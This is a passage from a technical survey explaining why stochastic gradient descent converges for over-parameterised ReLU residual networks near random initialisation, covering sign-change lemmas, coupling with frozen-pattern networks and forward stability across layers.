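# Convergence of SGD for Over-parameterised Residual Networks near Random Initialisation

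## Residual networks, random starting weights and the question about SGD

A neural network turns an input vector into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of adjustable numbers, the weights, and then applies a simple non-linear function to every entry of the result. Training means choosing the weights so that the outputs match known answers on a set of examples. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from random weights, then repeatedly picks an example or a small batch and moves the weights a short step in the direction that lowers the error on it.

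In a residual network, or ResNet, layers add a correction to the vector they receive instead of replacing it. Kaiming He and colleagues introduced the design in 2016. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) write in *Convergence Theory of Learning Over-parameterized ResNet* that practitioners can train residual networks with thousands of layers but can seldom train plain networks with more than thirty.

In 2018 and 2019 several groups proved that SGD, or plain gradient descent, drives down the error of such networks if the layers are wide enough. The proofs all use the fact that the weights in a very wide network hardly move from their random starting values. Close to those values, the network is much easier to analyse than in general.

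### Why the success of SGD needs explaining

These networks mostly use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function $\sigma(z)=\max\{0,z\}$. A unit is on when its input $z$ is positive and off otherwise.

Even a single unit with one weight $w$ shows the difficulty. With input 1 and target 1, its error is $\tfrac12(\sigma(w)-1)^2$. For negative $w$ the unit outputs 0, so the error is constant at ½. For positive $w$ the error is $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$, which falls to zero at $w=1$.

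This function is neither convex nor smooth, and optimisation theory usually relies on both properties. The error is ½ at $w=-1$ and 0 at $w=1$, so convexity would require it to be at most the average, ¼, at the midpoint, but it is ½ there. The function is not smooth because its slope jumps from 0 to −1 at $w=0$. Smoothness normally guarantees that a short enough step downhill lowers the error. There is also a problem in practice, because if $w$ starts out negative, the slope is zero and gradient descent never moves.

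A large network has many such kinks and flat stretches. Blum and Rivest proved decades ago that learning a neural network is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance in reasonable time. However, Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) write in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* that, in practice, ReLU networks that start from random weights "almost never suffer from non-smoothness or non-convexity". Zhang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect the error to behave well over the whole space of weights, and all the properties they prove hold only in a neighbourhood of the starting point.

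### The network and its starting weights

A residual block takes a vector $h$ with $m$ entries and returns

$$h+\theta\,\sigma(Wh),$$

where $W$ is an $m\times m$ weight matrix and $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately. The plain $h$ is the skip connection, the second term is the residual branch, and the number $\theta$ is the branch scale. Frei, Cao and Gu (2019), in *Algorithm-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Deep Residual Networks*, use the block in exactly this form. Other papers place the ReLU outside the sum, as $\sigma(h+\theta Wh)$, which changes details of the proofs but not their plan. A simple network with $L$ blocks is then

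$$h_0=\sigma(Ax),\qquad h_\ell=h_{\ell-1}+\theta\,\sigma(W_\ell h_{\ell-1}),\qquad f_W(x)=Bh_L .$$

The width is $m$ and the depth is $L$. In many of the proofs, only the matrices $W_1,\dots,W_L$ are trained, and the input matrix $A$ and the output matrix $B$ keep their random initial values. Training $B$ alone would be a convex problem, so Allen-Zhu, Li and Song fix $B$ to rule out that easy case as the explanation for their result.

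Gaussian initialisation draws every entry of $W_\ell$ independently from $\mathcal N(0,2/m)$, the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $2/m$. The factor 2 keeps the length of the signal roughly constant through one random layer. For a fixed vector $h$ of length 1, each entry of $Wh$ has variance $2/m$, so the squares of all $m$ entries add up to about 2. The ReLU sets roughly half of the entries to zero, which leaves $\sigma(Wh)$ with a length close to 1.

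Two norms measure how large a matrix is, and hence how far training has moved it. The Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The spectral norm $\|W\|_2$ is the greatest factor by which $W$ can lengthen a vector:

$$\|W\|_F=\Big(\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2\Big)^{1/2},\qquad \|W\|_2=\max_{\|v\|=1}\|Wv\| .$$

The spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm and is often far smaller. At a width of 10,000, a freshly drawn $W$ has entries of typical size 0.014, a Frobenius norm near 141 and a spectral norm near 2.8. The weights stay within radius $\tau$ of initialisation if $\|W_\ell-W_\ell^{(0)}\|\le\tau$ in one of these norms, where $W_\ell^{(0)}$ is the starting matrix. The choice of norm therefore matters when comparing theorems.

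### Training loss, population risk and high probability

Suppose there are $n$ training examples $(x_i,y_i)$, and let $\mathrm{loss}(W;x,y)$ be the error on a single example, for instance $\tfrac12\|f_W(x)-y\|^2$. The training loss is the average over the examples (some papers use the sum), and the population risk is the expected loss on a fresh example from the distribution $\mathcal D$ that produced the data:

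$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{loss}(W;x_i,y_i)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\,\mathrm{loss}(W;x,y).$$

A network can have a tiny training loss but a large population risk. Over-parameterised networks, which have far more weights than training examples, can even fit random labels, which contain no information about new data.

With a learning rate $\eta$, one step of SGD is

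$$W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta\,\nabla_W\,\mathrm{loss}(W_t;x_t,y_t),$$

where $W_t$ stands for all the trained weights after $t$ steps. At the kink of the ReLU, where no derivative exists, the proofs follow the usual software and count the unit as on. The theorems differ in where $(x_t,y_t)$ comes from. It may be a random pick from a fixed training set that SGD visits many times, or it may be a new draw from $\mathcal D$ at each step, as in Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?* With new draws, the average step points down the population risk itself.

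Because the starting weights are random, every theorem holds only "with high probability", meaning with probability at least $1-q$ for some very small $q$. Allen-Zhu and Li take $q=e^{-c\log^2 m}$ with a large constant $c$. Even with $c=1$ and a width of $m=1{,}000$, the value of $q$ is about $2\times10^{-21}$. The proofs need such a small $q$ because they first establish a statement for one input and one layer, then require it for all $n$ inputs and $L$ layers at once, which can multiply the chance of failure by $nL$ or more.

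### Activation patterns as diagonal matrices

For a given input, each ReLU either passes its value on unchanged or replaces it by zero. One can record these choices in a diagonal matrix $D$, with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. This matrix is the activation pattern, and it allows one to write the ReLU as a matrix product:

$$\sigma(Wx)=DWx .$$

Take three units and the input $x=(0.6,\,0.8)$, with starting weights

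$$W^{(0)}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-1&0.5\\0.5&-0.4\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^{(0)}x=\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\-0.2\\-0.02\end{pmatrix}.$$

Only the first unit is on, so $D^{(0)}=\mathrm{diag}(1,0,0)$ and the layer's output is $(0.6,\,0,\,0)$. Now let training shift a few of the weights by 0.05:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1.05&0\\-1&0.55\\0.55&-0.35\end{pmatrix},\qquad Wx=\begin{pmatrix}0.63\\-0.16\\0.05\end{pmatrix}.$$

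The pattern is now $D=\mathrm{diag}(1,0,1)$ because the third unit's input has changed sign, and the output is $(0.63,\,0,\,0.05)$. With the new weights but the old pattern, the output would be $D^{(0)}Wx=(0.63,\,0,\,0)$. The two outputs differ only in the third unit, by 0.05, which is less than the 0.07 by which that unit's input moved. In general, an input that changes sign has crossed zero, so it cannot end up further from zero than the distance it moved. Such sign changes are also rare, because a small shift can only carry an input across zero if it starts very near zero.

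The same notation turns a whole residual network into a product of matrices. Each block becomes $(I+\theta D_\ell W_\ell)h$, with $I$ the identity matrix, and

$$f_W(x)=B\,(I+\theta D_LW_L)\cdots(I+\theta D_1W_1)\,D_0Ax .$$

This is not a simple formula because the matrices $D_\ell$ depend on the weights and on the input. The frozen-pattern network, which several papers call the pseudo-network, removes the dependence on the weights by using the trained weights $W_\ell$ with the patterns $D_\ell^{(0)}$ from initialisation.

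Freezing the patterns makes the output for a given input a polynomial in the weights, which removes the kinks. If only one layer is trained, the output is linear in the weights and the squared error is convex. In the one-weight example, freezing the unit in its on state turns the error into $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ everywhere. Freezing it in its off state would leave nothing to train, but this is very unlikely in a wide layer, because each random unit is on for a given input with probability one half, so the chance that all $m$ are off is $2^{-m}$. If several layers are trained, the output contains products of their weights and convexity is lost, though the output is still linear in each layer separately. The frozen patterns depend only on the input and the random starting weights, so they can be analysed like any other random matrices throughout training.

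A related simplification goes further and makes the network linear in all of its weights at once. The neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018, is the inner product $K(x,\tilde x)=\langle\nabla_W f_{W^{(0)}}(x),\,\nabla_W f_{W^{(0)}}(\tilde x)\rangle$ of the network's gradients at the starting weights for two inputs. According to *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025), in the limit of infinite width the kernel stays fixed during training and the network behaves as a linear model. How much of this carries over to finite width is a separate question.

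### From two layers to deep residual networks

The idea of comparing a network with its frozen-pattern version goes back to Li and Liang's *Learning Overparameterized Neural Networks via Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Data* (2018). They studied networks with one hidden layer on data that fall into well-separated clusters, and proved that SGD reaches a small error on new data when the width is polynomial in the number of clusters, the inverse of their separation and the inverse of the target error. The proof relies on the weights staying near their starting values, and on each unit being less likely to change sign within a given number of steps when the network has more units.

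They also measured both effects. On synthetic data with ten classes and 1,000 training points, fewer than a tenth of the hidden units changed their pattern and the weight matrix moved by less than a tenth of its initial Frobenius norm, while test accuracy quickly reached 100%. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, both effects were weaker but grew stronger as the network got wider.

Li and Liang explain how a network can learn so much while its weights move so little. The random parts of the weights largely cancel one another in the output, while the small changes from training all push the output in the same direction and add up.

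Results for deep networks followed within months. In November 2018 Allen-Zhu, Li and Song proved that SGD brings the training loss of deep ReLU networks close to zero, whether the networks are plain, convolutional or residual. In the same month Zou, Cao and colleagues (2018) gave a convergence proof for classification with deep ReLU networks in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Optimizes Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks*. Also that month, Du, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied residual networks in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, using plain gradient descent and smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang (2018) considered population risk rather than training loss in *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers*, and showed that wide two- and three-layer networks can learn whatever smaller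 networks with smooth activations compute.

Work in 2019 refined these results for residual networks. Zhang and colleagues raised the permitted branch scale from about $1/L$ to about $1/\sqrt L$. Frei and colleagues bounded the error on new data for networks whose width grows only logarithmically with depth. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that SGD on a three-layer residual network can learn some functions from far fewer examples than any kernel method needs.

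More recent work has tried to prove convergence without requiring the weights to stay near their initial values. Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, points out that older guarantees typically require very large widths and small learning rates, and proves convergence without these requirements for a broad family of architectures that includes transformers. The theorem assumes that the activation function has a convergent power series around every point, which the ReLU lacks at its kink. In general, it shows that training reaches the neighbourhood of a point where the gradient vanishes. For ReLU networks, the proofs near initialisation remain the natural way to understand how SGD can succeed.

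### The argument in outline

The proofs first show that, simultaneously for all weights within radius $\tau$ of the starting point, the activation patterns match those at initialisation except at a small share of the units. This coupling step means that inside the radius, the real network and the frozen-pattern network have nearly the same outputs or gradients. It has to cover all nearby weights because the weights SGD finds depend on the random start in ways that nobody can track.

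Coupling lets us transfer useful properties from the frozen-pattern network to the real one. Proofs about training loss use the property that the gradient is large whenever the loss is large, so each step reduces the loss substantially. Allen-Zhu and Li instead show that a fixed set of weights near initialisation, called a comparator, fits the target well, and that SGD cannot keep doing much worse than it.

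All of this holds only while the weights stay inside the radius, and they stay there because the loss falls. As the loss shrinks, so do the gradients, so the steps add up to a limited distance, which a large enough width keeps below $\tau$. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2018) makes this argument for networks with one hidden layer. Weights that stay close to their starting values preserve the patterns, stable patterns make the loss fall quickly, and the quick fall keeps the weights close. The argument is an induction over the steps of training, so it isn't circular. If the weights have stayed inside the radius up to step $t$, the loss has fallen fast enough to keep them inside at step $t+1$.

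Extending the training result to new data relies on concentration, the tendency of an average of many random terms to lie close to its expected value. Frei and colleagues show that networks within a small radius of initialisation form a limited class, so with enough examples the average training error is close to the expected error for every network in the class. Allen-Zhu and Li draw a new example at each step and use concentration to relate the losses during SGD to the population risk. Both approaches also assume that the labels follow a pattern that some network near initialisation can express. The training result does not need this assumption, but a result about new data does, because a wide enough network can fit random labels as easily as real ones.

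## Why small weight changes flip few ReLU units

The coupling step begins with a single layer and a single input $x$ of length 1. At initialisation the layer's ReLU units receive the values $g=W^{(0)}x$, and after some training they receive $g+g'$, where $g'=(W-W^{(0)})x$. If $W$ stays within spectral-norm distance $\tau$ of $W^{(0)}$, then $g'$ has length at most $\tau$. We therefore need to know how many entries of a random vector can change sign when we add a short vector to it.

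### The sign-change lemma

Allen-Zhu and Li answer this with a short lemma. Suppose that $g$ has $m$ independent entries from $\mathcal N(0,1/m)$, so that its length is close to 1, and let $\rho$ be a number between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least $1-e^{-\Omega(m\rho^{2/3})}$, every vector $g'$ of length at most $\rho$ satisfies

$$\|D'\|_0\le O(m\rho^{2/3})\qquad\text{and}\qquad \|D'g\|\le\|g'\| .$$

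Here $D'$ is the new activation pattern minus the old one, a diagonal matrix with $\pm1$ for each unit that changes sign and 0 elsewhere. $\|D'\|_0$ is the number of non-zero entries, and so the number of sign changes. Up to sign, the vector $D'g$ keeps the entries of $g$ for units that change sign and sets the rest to zero. $O$ and $\Omega$ hide constant factors that do not depend on $m$ or $\rho$.

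Under the initialisation with variance $2/m$, the entries of $g$ are larger by a factor of $\sqrt2$. Dividing both $g$ and $g'$ by $\sqrt2$ changes no signs, so the lemma applies with $\rho=\tau/\sqrt2$. In general, $\rho$ measures the length of the move relative to the length of the starting vector.

The inequality for the flipped part holds because adding $g'_j$ to $g_j$ can carry it across zero only if $|g'_j|\ge|g_j|$. Each entry of the flipped part is therefore no larger in absolute value than the matching entry of $g'$, so the length of the flipped part is at most the length of $g'$.

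To count the flips, fix a threshold $\xi>0$ and treat units that start near zero separately from units that the move carries far.

Some units start near zero, with $|g_j|\le\xi$. The density of $\mathcal N(0,1/m)$ is at most $\sqrt{m/2\pi}$, so each unit falls in this group with probability at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\xi\sqrt m\approx0.8\,\xi\sqrt m$. On average the group has at most $0.8\,\xi m^{3/2}$ members. The entries $g_j$ are independent, so by a Chernoff bound (a standard estimate for sums of independent 0/1 variables) the actual number is $O(\xi m^{3/2})$ except with probability $e^{-\Omega(\xi m^{3/2})}$. The proof counts all of these units as flipped.

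A unit with $|g_j|>\xi$ can flip only if the change $g'_j$ satisfies $|g'_j|>\xi$. Each such unit that flips therefore contributes more than $\xi^2$ to $\|g'\|^2$. Since $\|g'\|^2\le\rho^2$, at most $\rho^2/\xi^2$ of these units can flip.

The total is at most of order

$$\xi m^{3/2}+\frac{\rho^2}{\xi^2}.$$

A higher threshold $\xi$ puts more units in the near-zero group, but flipping any other unit then requires a larger change in its input. The two terms balance when $\xi^3$ is of order $\rho^2/m^{3/2}$, or $\xi$ is of order $\rho^{2/3}/\sqrt m$. Allen-Zhu and Li take $\xi=\rho^{2/3}/(2\sqrt m)$, which makes both terms a constant times $m\rho^{2/3}$.

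### The count for a million units

When $m=10^6$ and $\rho=10^{-3}$, the quantity $m\rho^{2/3}$ is 10,000. The entries of $g$ have a standard deviation of $10^{-3}$, and Allen-Zhu and Li's threshold is $\xi=5\times10^{-6}$. About 4,000 units start within $\xi$ of zero, and at most $\rho^2/\xi^2=40{,}000$ others can flip. At most about 44,000 units can therefore flip, or 4.4% of the layer.

The threshold $\xi$ is convenient but not optimal. Minimising $0.8\,\xi m^{3/2}+\rho^2/\xi^2$ over $\xi$ gives a threshold about 2.7 times as high and a total of about 16,300 units, with roughly 10,800 near zero and 5,400 others.

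How close is this to the truth? Imagine an adversary who sees $g$ and wants to flip as many signs as possible with a move of length $\rho$. Flipping unit $j$ costs $g_j^2$ of the squared length, so the best plan is to flip the smallest entries first. If the adversary flips every unit with $|g_j|\le t$, the total cost is about

$$m\int_0^t u^2\sqrt{\frac{2m}{\pi}}\,du=\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,\frac{m^{3/2}t^3}{3}.$$

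Setting this equal to $\rho^2$ gives $t\approx1.56\,\rho^{2/3}/\sqrt m$. The number of flipped units is then

$$\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,m^{3/2}t\approx1.24\,m\rho^{2/3},$$

which is 12,400 in the example. The calculation treats the density of $g_j$ as constant close to zero, which is accurate for small $\rho$. Since some move really does flip this many units, no better proof can raise the exponent $2/3$, and the two-group argument with its best threshold overshoots by only about 30%.

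The flipped units also carry very little of the signal. In a random vector of length 1 with a million entries, 12,400 entries chosen at random would together have a length of about 0.11. The entries the adversary flips have a combined length of 0.001, because they are the smallest.

### Concentrated and evenly spread moves

The adversary's move is unusual because it is tailored to $g$. A move of the same length in a random direction, independent of $g$, flips each sign with probability about $\rho/\pi$, so it flips about 320 units in the example. If the adversary can choose the direction of each unit's move but must move every unit by the same distance, $\rho/\sqrt m=10^{-6}$, it can flip only the roughly 800 units that start within $10^{-6}$ of zero. This count is proportional to $\rho$ instead of $\rho^{2/3}$.

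A bound on how unevenly the weights move therefore improves the result. Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang use such a bound for two- and three-layer networks. They measure the change in the weights by the fourth root of the sum of the fourth powers of the distances each unit's weight vector moves. This norm gives more weight than the Frobenius norm to a few units that move a long way. In the two-group argument, each flip from beyond $\xi$ now adds at least $\xi^4$ to the sum. If the sum is limited to its value for an evenly spread move of total length $\rho$, balancing the groups gives a count of order $m\rho^{4/5}$. Ignoring constants, that is about 4,000 in the example, compared with 10,000 for $m\rho^{2/3}$.

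The effect of width depends on how $\rho$ changes with $m$. Matus Telgarsky's *Deep learning theory lecture notes* use standard normal starting weights, so $g$ has length about $\sqrt m$ and a weight change of Frobenius norm $\tau$ corresponds to $\rho=\tau/\sqrt m$. With probability at least $1-q$, the patterns of two weight matrices within $\tau$ of initialisation differ in at most $m^{2/3}\big(3\tau^{2/3}+\sqrt{\ln(1/q)}\big)$ units. The number of flips can thus grow with the width, but their share of the layer falls like $m^{-1/3}$. The adversary's calculation gives the following figures for $\tau=1$.

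| Width $m$ | $\rho$ | Most flips for any move | Most flips if all units move equally far |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^3$ | 0.032 | 124 (12.4%) | 25 (2.5%) |
| $10^6$ | 0.001 | 12,400 (1.24%) | 800 (0.08%) |
| $10^9$ | 0.00003 | 1.24 million (0.124%) | 25,000 (0.0025%) |

### Why the bound must hold for all nearby weights at once

The figure of 320 flips for an independent move does not apply to SGD, even though SGD isn't designed to flip signs, because the trained weights depend on the starting weights from the first step. A unit that is off for an example receives no update from that example, so the change in the weights already depends on the signs of $g$.

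Allen-Zhu, Li and Song therefore treat the change as if an adversary had picked it after seeing the random start. A statement that holds simultaneously for every weight matrix within the radius also holds for the one that SGD finds. This approach gives a weaker bound, with exponent $2/3$ instead of 1.

The lemma gives one event, of very high probability, on which the bound holds for every $g'$. It would be much weaker to claim that, for each fixed $g'$, the bound holds with high probability, because the rare bad draws of $g$ could be different for each $g'$. SGD might then always end up at a $g'$ that is bad for the actual draw.

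The usual way to extend a statement from a fixed vector to all vectors fails for $g'$, because $g'$ has $m$ entries. That method takes a net, a finite set of points such that every vector lies close to one of them, then proves the statement for each point and adds up the probabilities of failure. A net with spacing $\epsilon$, relative to the length of the move, needs about $(1/\epsilon)^m$ points, and the probability of failure at each point is about $e^{-cm\rho^{2/3}}$ for some constant $c$. For small $\rho$, these probabilities add up to more than 1, so the sum gives no useful bound.

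The two-group proof needs no net over the possible moves. The near-zero group depends only on $g$, so a single random event bounds its size for every move at once. The bound on the other units is deterministic. In the example with $\xi=5\times10^{-6}$, the near-zero group has about 4,000 members on average, and by the Chernoff bound, the probability that it has more than twice that many is below $10^{-577}$.

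The chance of failure is small enough that the argument can also cover all the training inputs. A net does work for covering every possible input, because an input has only $d$ entries and $d$ can be much smaller than the width. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* uses this method to bound how far the hidden layers' outputs move in plain deep networks. Earlier arguments tracked the change layer by layer and gained a constant factor $C$ at each layer, so their bounds grew like $C^L$.

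The 2025 proof first treats a finite set of $N$ inputs, for which the required width grows only with $\log N$. It then takes a net fine enough that an input and its nearest net point still give nearly the same result after $L$ layers. Such a net has at most $(1+2C^L\sqrt m)^d$ points. With $C=2$, $L=10$, $d=100$ and $m=10^6$, this is about $10^{631}$, but its natural logarithm is only about 1,450. The exponential factor $C^L$ therefore affects the required width only through its logarithm. The final bound holds for all inputs of length 1 and, for standard normal starting weights, is of order $L^2\tau/\sqrt m$ up to logarithms.

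Allen-Zhu and Li need a similar net for the second trained layer of their three-layer network, since that layer's input depends on the trained weights of the first. The input has only one more entry than the network's output, so the net stays small.

### Why few flips mean a small change of output

Suppose the output matrix $B$ has $k$ rows and independent entries from $\mathcal N(0,1/m)$. For a network with one hidden layer, the difference between the real output and the frozen-pattern output is

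$$BDWx-BD^{(0)}Wx=B\,(D-D^{(0)})\,Wx .$$

The vector $(D-D^{(0)})Wx$ is zero except at the flipped units, where each entry is no larger than the distance the unit's input moved. The vector therefore has length at most $\rho$.

Since the spectral norm of $B$ is of order 1, the difference is at most a constant times $\rho$. This bound alone does not make the difference negligible, because the weight change can also alter the output by a constant times $\rho$ with the pattern held fixed. The proof needs the error from the flips to be smaller than the effect of the weight change itself.

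The extra factor comes from sparsity. A vector is $s$-sparse if at most $s$ of its entries are non-zero. Allen-Zhu and Li show that, for $s$ up to order $m/\log^2m$, with high probability all $s$-sparse vectors $v$ satisfy

$$\|Bv\|\le O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt k+\sqrt s\,\log m}{\sqrt m}\right)\|v\| .$$

When $k$ is small, the factor is $\sqrt{s/m}$ up to logarithms, because the nonzero entries of $v$ multiply only $s$ columns of $B$. For a fixed choice of columns, these form a $k\times s$ random matrix with spectral norm of order $(\sqrt k+\sqrt s)/\sqrt m$. Here too the bound must hold for every sparse vector, because training uses $B$ to compute the gradients and so the set of flipped units may depend on $B$. There are at most $m^s=e^{s\log m}$ choices of columns. The extra factor $\log m$ in the bound lowers the probability of failure for each choice to $e^{-\Omega(k+s\log^2m)}$, which is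 small enough for a union bound over all of them.

With $s$ of order $m\rho^{2/3}$, the factor $\sqrt{s/m}$ is of order $\rho^{1/3}$, and

$$\|BDWx-BD^{(0)}Wx\|\le\widetilde O(\rho^{1/3})\cdot\rho=\widetilde O(\rho^{4/3}),$$

where the tilde hides logarithms. For small $\rho$ this is less than the effect of order $\rho$ that the weight change can have directly.

A cube root shrinks slowly, though. In the example with 12,400 flips among a million units, $\sqrt{s/m}$ is 0.11, but multiplying by $\log m$ gives about 1.5, which is no better than the spectral norm. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song have a sharper version for deep networks, with $\sqrt{s\log m}$ in place of $\sqrt s\log m$, which would give about 0.41. For a single output, one can calculate the worst case directly as the length of the vector formed by the 12,400 largest entries of $B$, about 0.32. The flips can therefore change the output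 by at most 0.0003, while the weight change can shift it by up to 0.0007 with the activation pattern fixed. Making the weight change a thousand times smaller, $\rho=10^{-6}$, reduces the largest possible effect of the flips from just under half of the largest direct effect to about 6% of it.

When only this one layer is trained, the frozen-pattern network is linear in the weights, so the same estimate shows how far the real network is from linear. In Telgarsky's scaling, with output weights of size at most $1/\sqrt m$, the error is at most

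$$\frac{6\,\tau^{4/3}+2\,\tau\,\ln(1/q)^{1/4}}{m^{1/6}} .$$

At $\tau=1$ and $m=10^6$, the first term is already 0.6, while the linear part of the network can change its output by only about 0.7. When the comparison is with the starting weights, the adversary's count gives a better figure, 0.11. But the rate is still $m^{-1/6}$, so halving the error takes 64 times the width.

Gradients are more sensitive to flips than outputs are. When a unit switches on, its output rises continuously from zero, but its derivative jumps to its full value. *Towards moderate overparameterization* (2019) bounds this effect for a network with one hidden layer, using the Jacobian $\mathcal J(W)$, the matrix of derivatives of all $n$ training outputs with respect to the weights:

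$$\|\mathcal J(W)-\mathcal J(\widetilde W)\|\le\|v\|_\infty\,\|X\|\,\max_i\sqrt{s_i}.$$

Here $v$ contains the output weights, $\|v\|_\infty$ is their largest absolute value, the rows of $X$ are the training inputs, and $s_i$ is the number of units whose state for input $x_i$ differs between $W$ and $\widetilde W$. With output weights of $\pm1/\sqrt m$, the factor $\sqrt{s/m}$ appears again, so the gradient error is of order $\rho^{1/3}$. The output error is much smaller because it has an additional factor of $\rho$. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song obtain the same powers, $1/3$ and $4/3$, for deep networks.

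### Li and Liang's coupling of gradients

Li and Liang had used a simpler argument for networks with one hidden layer, in which they follow each unit separately. The argument is clearest in their simplified setting, where the data consist of $k$ classes with $l$ distinct points each and training uses plain gradient descent on all $kl$ points. The starting weight vectors $w_r^{(0)}$ have independent entries with standard deviation $\sigma=1/\sqrt m$, and the output weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution and stay fixed.

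The gradient for unit $r$ has the form

$$\sum_{p=1}^{kl}c_{r,p}(w)\,\mathbf 1[\langle w_r,x_p\rangle\ge0]\,x_p .$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the unit is on for the point $x_p$ and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $c_{r,p}(w)$ combines the frequency of the point, the unit's output weights and the network's current prediction errors. Li and Liang's pseudo-gradient replaces $w_r$ with $w_r^{(0)}$ inside the indicator only. It still uses the real network's prediction errors, so it isn't quite the gradient of the frozen-pattern network.

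Their coupling lemma (Lemma 5.1) uses a threshold $\xi$ like the one above. With high probability, for any number of steps up to order $\xi/\eta$ (ignoring logarithms), the gradient and the pseudo-gradient are exactly equal for at least a fraction

$$1-\frac{e\,\xi\,kl}{\sigma}$$

of the units, with $e\approx2.718$.

All output weights are below some $C$ that grows only logarithmically, so every gradient has length at most $C$, and a unit's weight vector moves by at most $C\eta t$ in $t$ steps. For $t\le\xi/(2C\eta)$ this is at most $\xi/2$. The $kl$ points have length 1, so the unit's input at each point also changes by at most $\xi/2$. If that input starts at least $\xi$ away from zero at all $kl$ points, it keeps its sign at every point, and the two gradients agree for that unit. For a single point, a unit's input starts within $\xi$ of zero with probability below $e\xi/\sigma$. Summing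 this over the $kl$ points gives the fraction in the lemma.

Li and Liang's synthetic data has ten classes with two components each, which corresponds to 20 points. With 20 points and a million units, guaranteeing that 90% of the units are coupled requires $\xi$ to be at most $1.8\times10^{-6}$, so each unit may move by up to $0.9\times10^{-6}$. If every unit moves that far, the weight matrix moves by about $0.9\times10^{-3}$ in Frobenius norm. If we knew only this norm, the adversary's count of flips, summed over the 20 points, would guarantee that just 77% of the units are coupled.

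The lemma also shows why a wider network can train for more steps while the coupling holds. To keep the share of coupled units fixed, $\xi$ must shrink in proportion to $\sigma=1/\sqrt m$. Li and Liang's learning rate $\eta$ shrinks faster, like $1/m$, so the permitted number of steps $\xi/\eta$ grows like $\sqrt m$. The number of steps needed hardly depends on the width, so a wide enough network reaches a small error within the permitted number.

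In a deeper network, a unit's input changes because its own weights move and because the layers below send it a different vector. A bound on the movement of each weight vector does not directly limit this combined change. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song split the change into a part with total length at most $\rho$ and a part whose entries are each at most $\kappa$. If a unit starts more than $\xi+\kappa$ from zero, the length-bounded part must move it by more than $\xi$ to flip it. Putting $\xi+\kappa$ in place of $\xi$ in the near-zero group gives a count of order

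$$m\rho^{2/3}+\kappa\,m^{3/2},$$

and they apply this bound in one layer after another.

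## How skip connections keep the changes small in deep networks

In a deep network, a unit that changes sign in one layer alters the next layer's input. This can change the sign of more units there, which alters the input of the layer after that. Extending the coupling argument from one layer to $L$ layers requires showing that these knock-on changes stay small.

### Why a layer-by-layer bound explodes

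Take a plain network with layers $h_\ell=\sigma(W_\ell h_{\ell-1})$, and let $\Delta_\ell$ be the distance between the hidden state $h_\ell$ after training and its value $h_\ell^{(0)}$ at initialisation. The ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so

$$\Delta_\ell\le\|W_\ell\|_2\,\Delta_{\ell-1}+\tau\,\|h_{\ell-1}^{(0)}\| .$$

The starting states have length close to 1, but each matrix has a spectral norm of about 2.83. The bound is about $18{,}000\,\tau$ after 10 layers and about $2\times10^{13}\,\tau$ after 30.

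Counting sign changes does not by itself remove the exponential dependence on depth. If few units change sign in each layer, the hidden states stay close to their initial values, which in turn keeps the number of sign changes small. But each of these two steps loses a constant factor $C$, so a proof that alternates between them through $L$ layers accumulates a factor of $C^L$.

The recursion is far too pessimistic because it assumes that every layer stretches the change by its full spectral norm. A random layer stretches vectors that much only in special directions, and it roughly preserves the length of a vector chosen independently of its weights.

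### Forward stability in plain networks

Allen-Zhu, Li and Song prove that the changes grow only polynomially with depth. Suppose every weight matrix stays within spectral-norm distance $\tau$ of its starting value, where $\tau$ is at most a small constant times $1/(L^{9/2}\log^3m)$. Then, with probability at least $1-e^{-\Omega(m\tau^{2/3}L)}$, all such weights satisfy

$$\|D_\ell-D_\ell^{(0)}\|_0\le O(m\tau^{2/3}L),\qquad \|h_\ell-h_\ell^{(0)}\|\le O(\tau L^{5/2}\sqrt{\log m})$$

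in every layer. They call this forward stability.

The proof begins with the matrix product that carries a change from layer $a$ to layer $b$ at initialisation, $W_bD_{b-1}W_{b-1}\cdots D_aW_a$. Each layer multiplies the squared length of a fixed vector by a random factor that differs from 1 by about $1/\sqrt m$. Over $L$ layers the logarithms of these factors add up to a fluctuation of order $\sqrt{L/m}$, so the length stays within a constant factor of its original value except with probability $e^{-\Omega(m/L)}$.

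The patterns $D_\ell$ depend on the same weights, but this isn't a problem because each unit is on with probability one half, whatever the size of its response to any other vector. Reversing the sign of a unit's weight vector switches the unit between on and off without changing the size of that response, and both signs are equally likely.

The failure probability $e^{-\Omega(m/L)}$ is small enough for a union bound over a net of the vectors supported on a given set of about $m/L$ entries. Any other vector splits into $O(L)$ such pieces. Summing over the pieces bounds the spectral norm of the whole product by $O(\sqrt L)$, whereas multiplying the norms of the individual factors would give a bound of $2.83^L$.

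The next step is to trace each change back to the layer where it arose. Write $g_\ell=W_\ell h_{\ell-1}$ for the inputs of the units in layer $\ell$ and $W_a'=W_a-W_a^{(0)}$ for the change in the weights. Then

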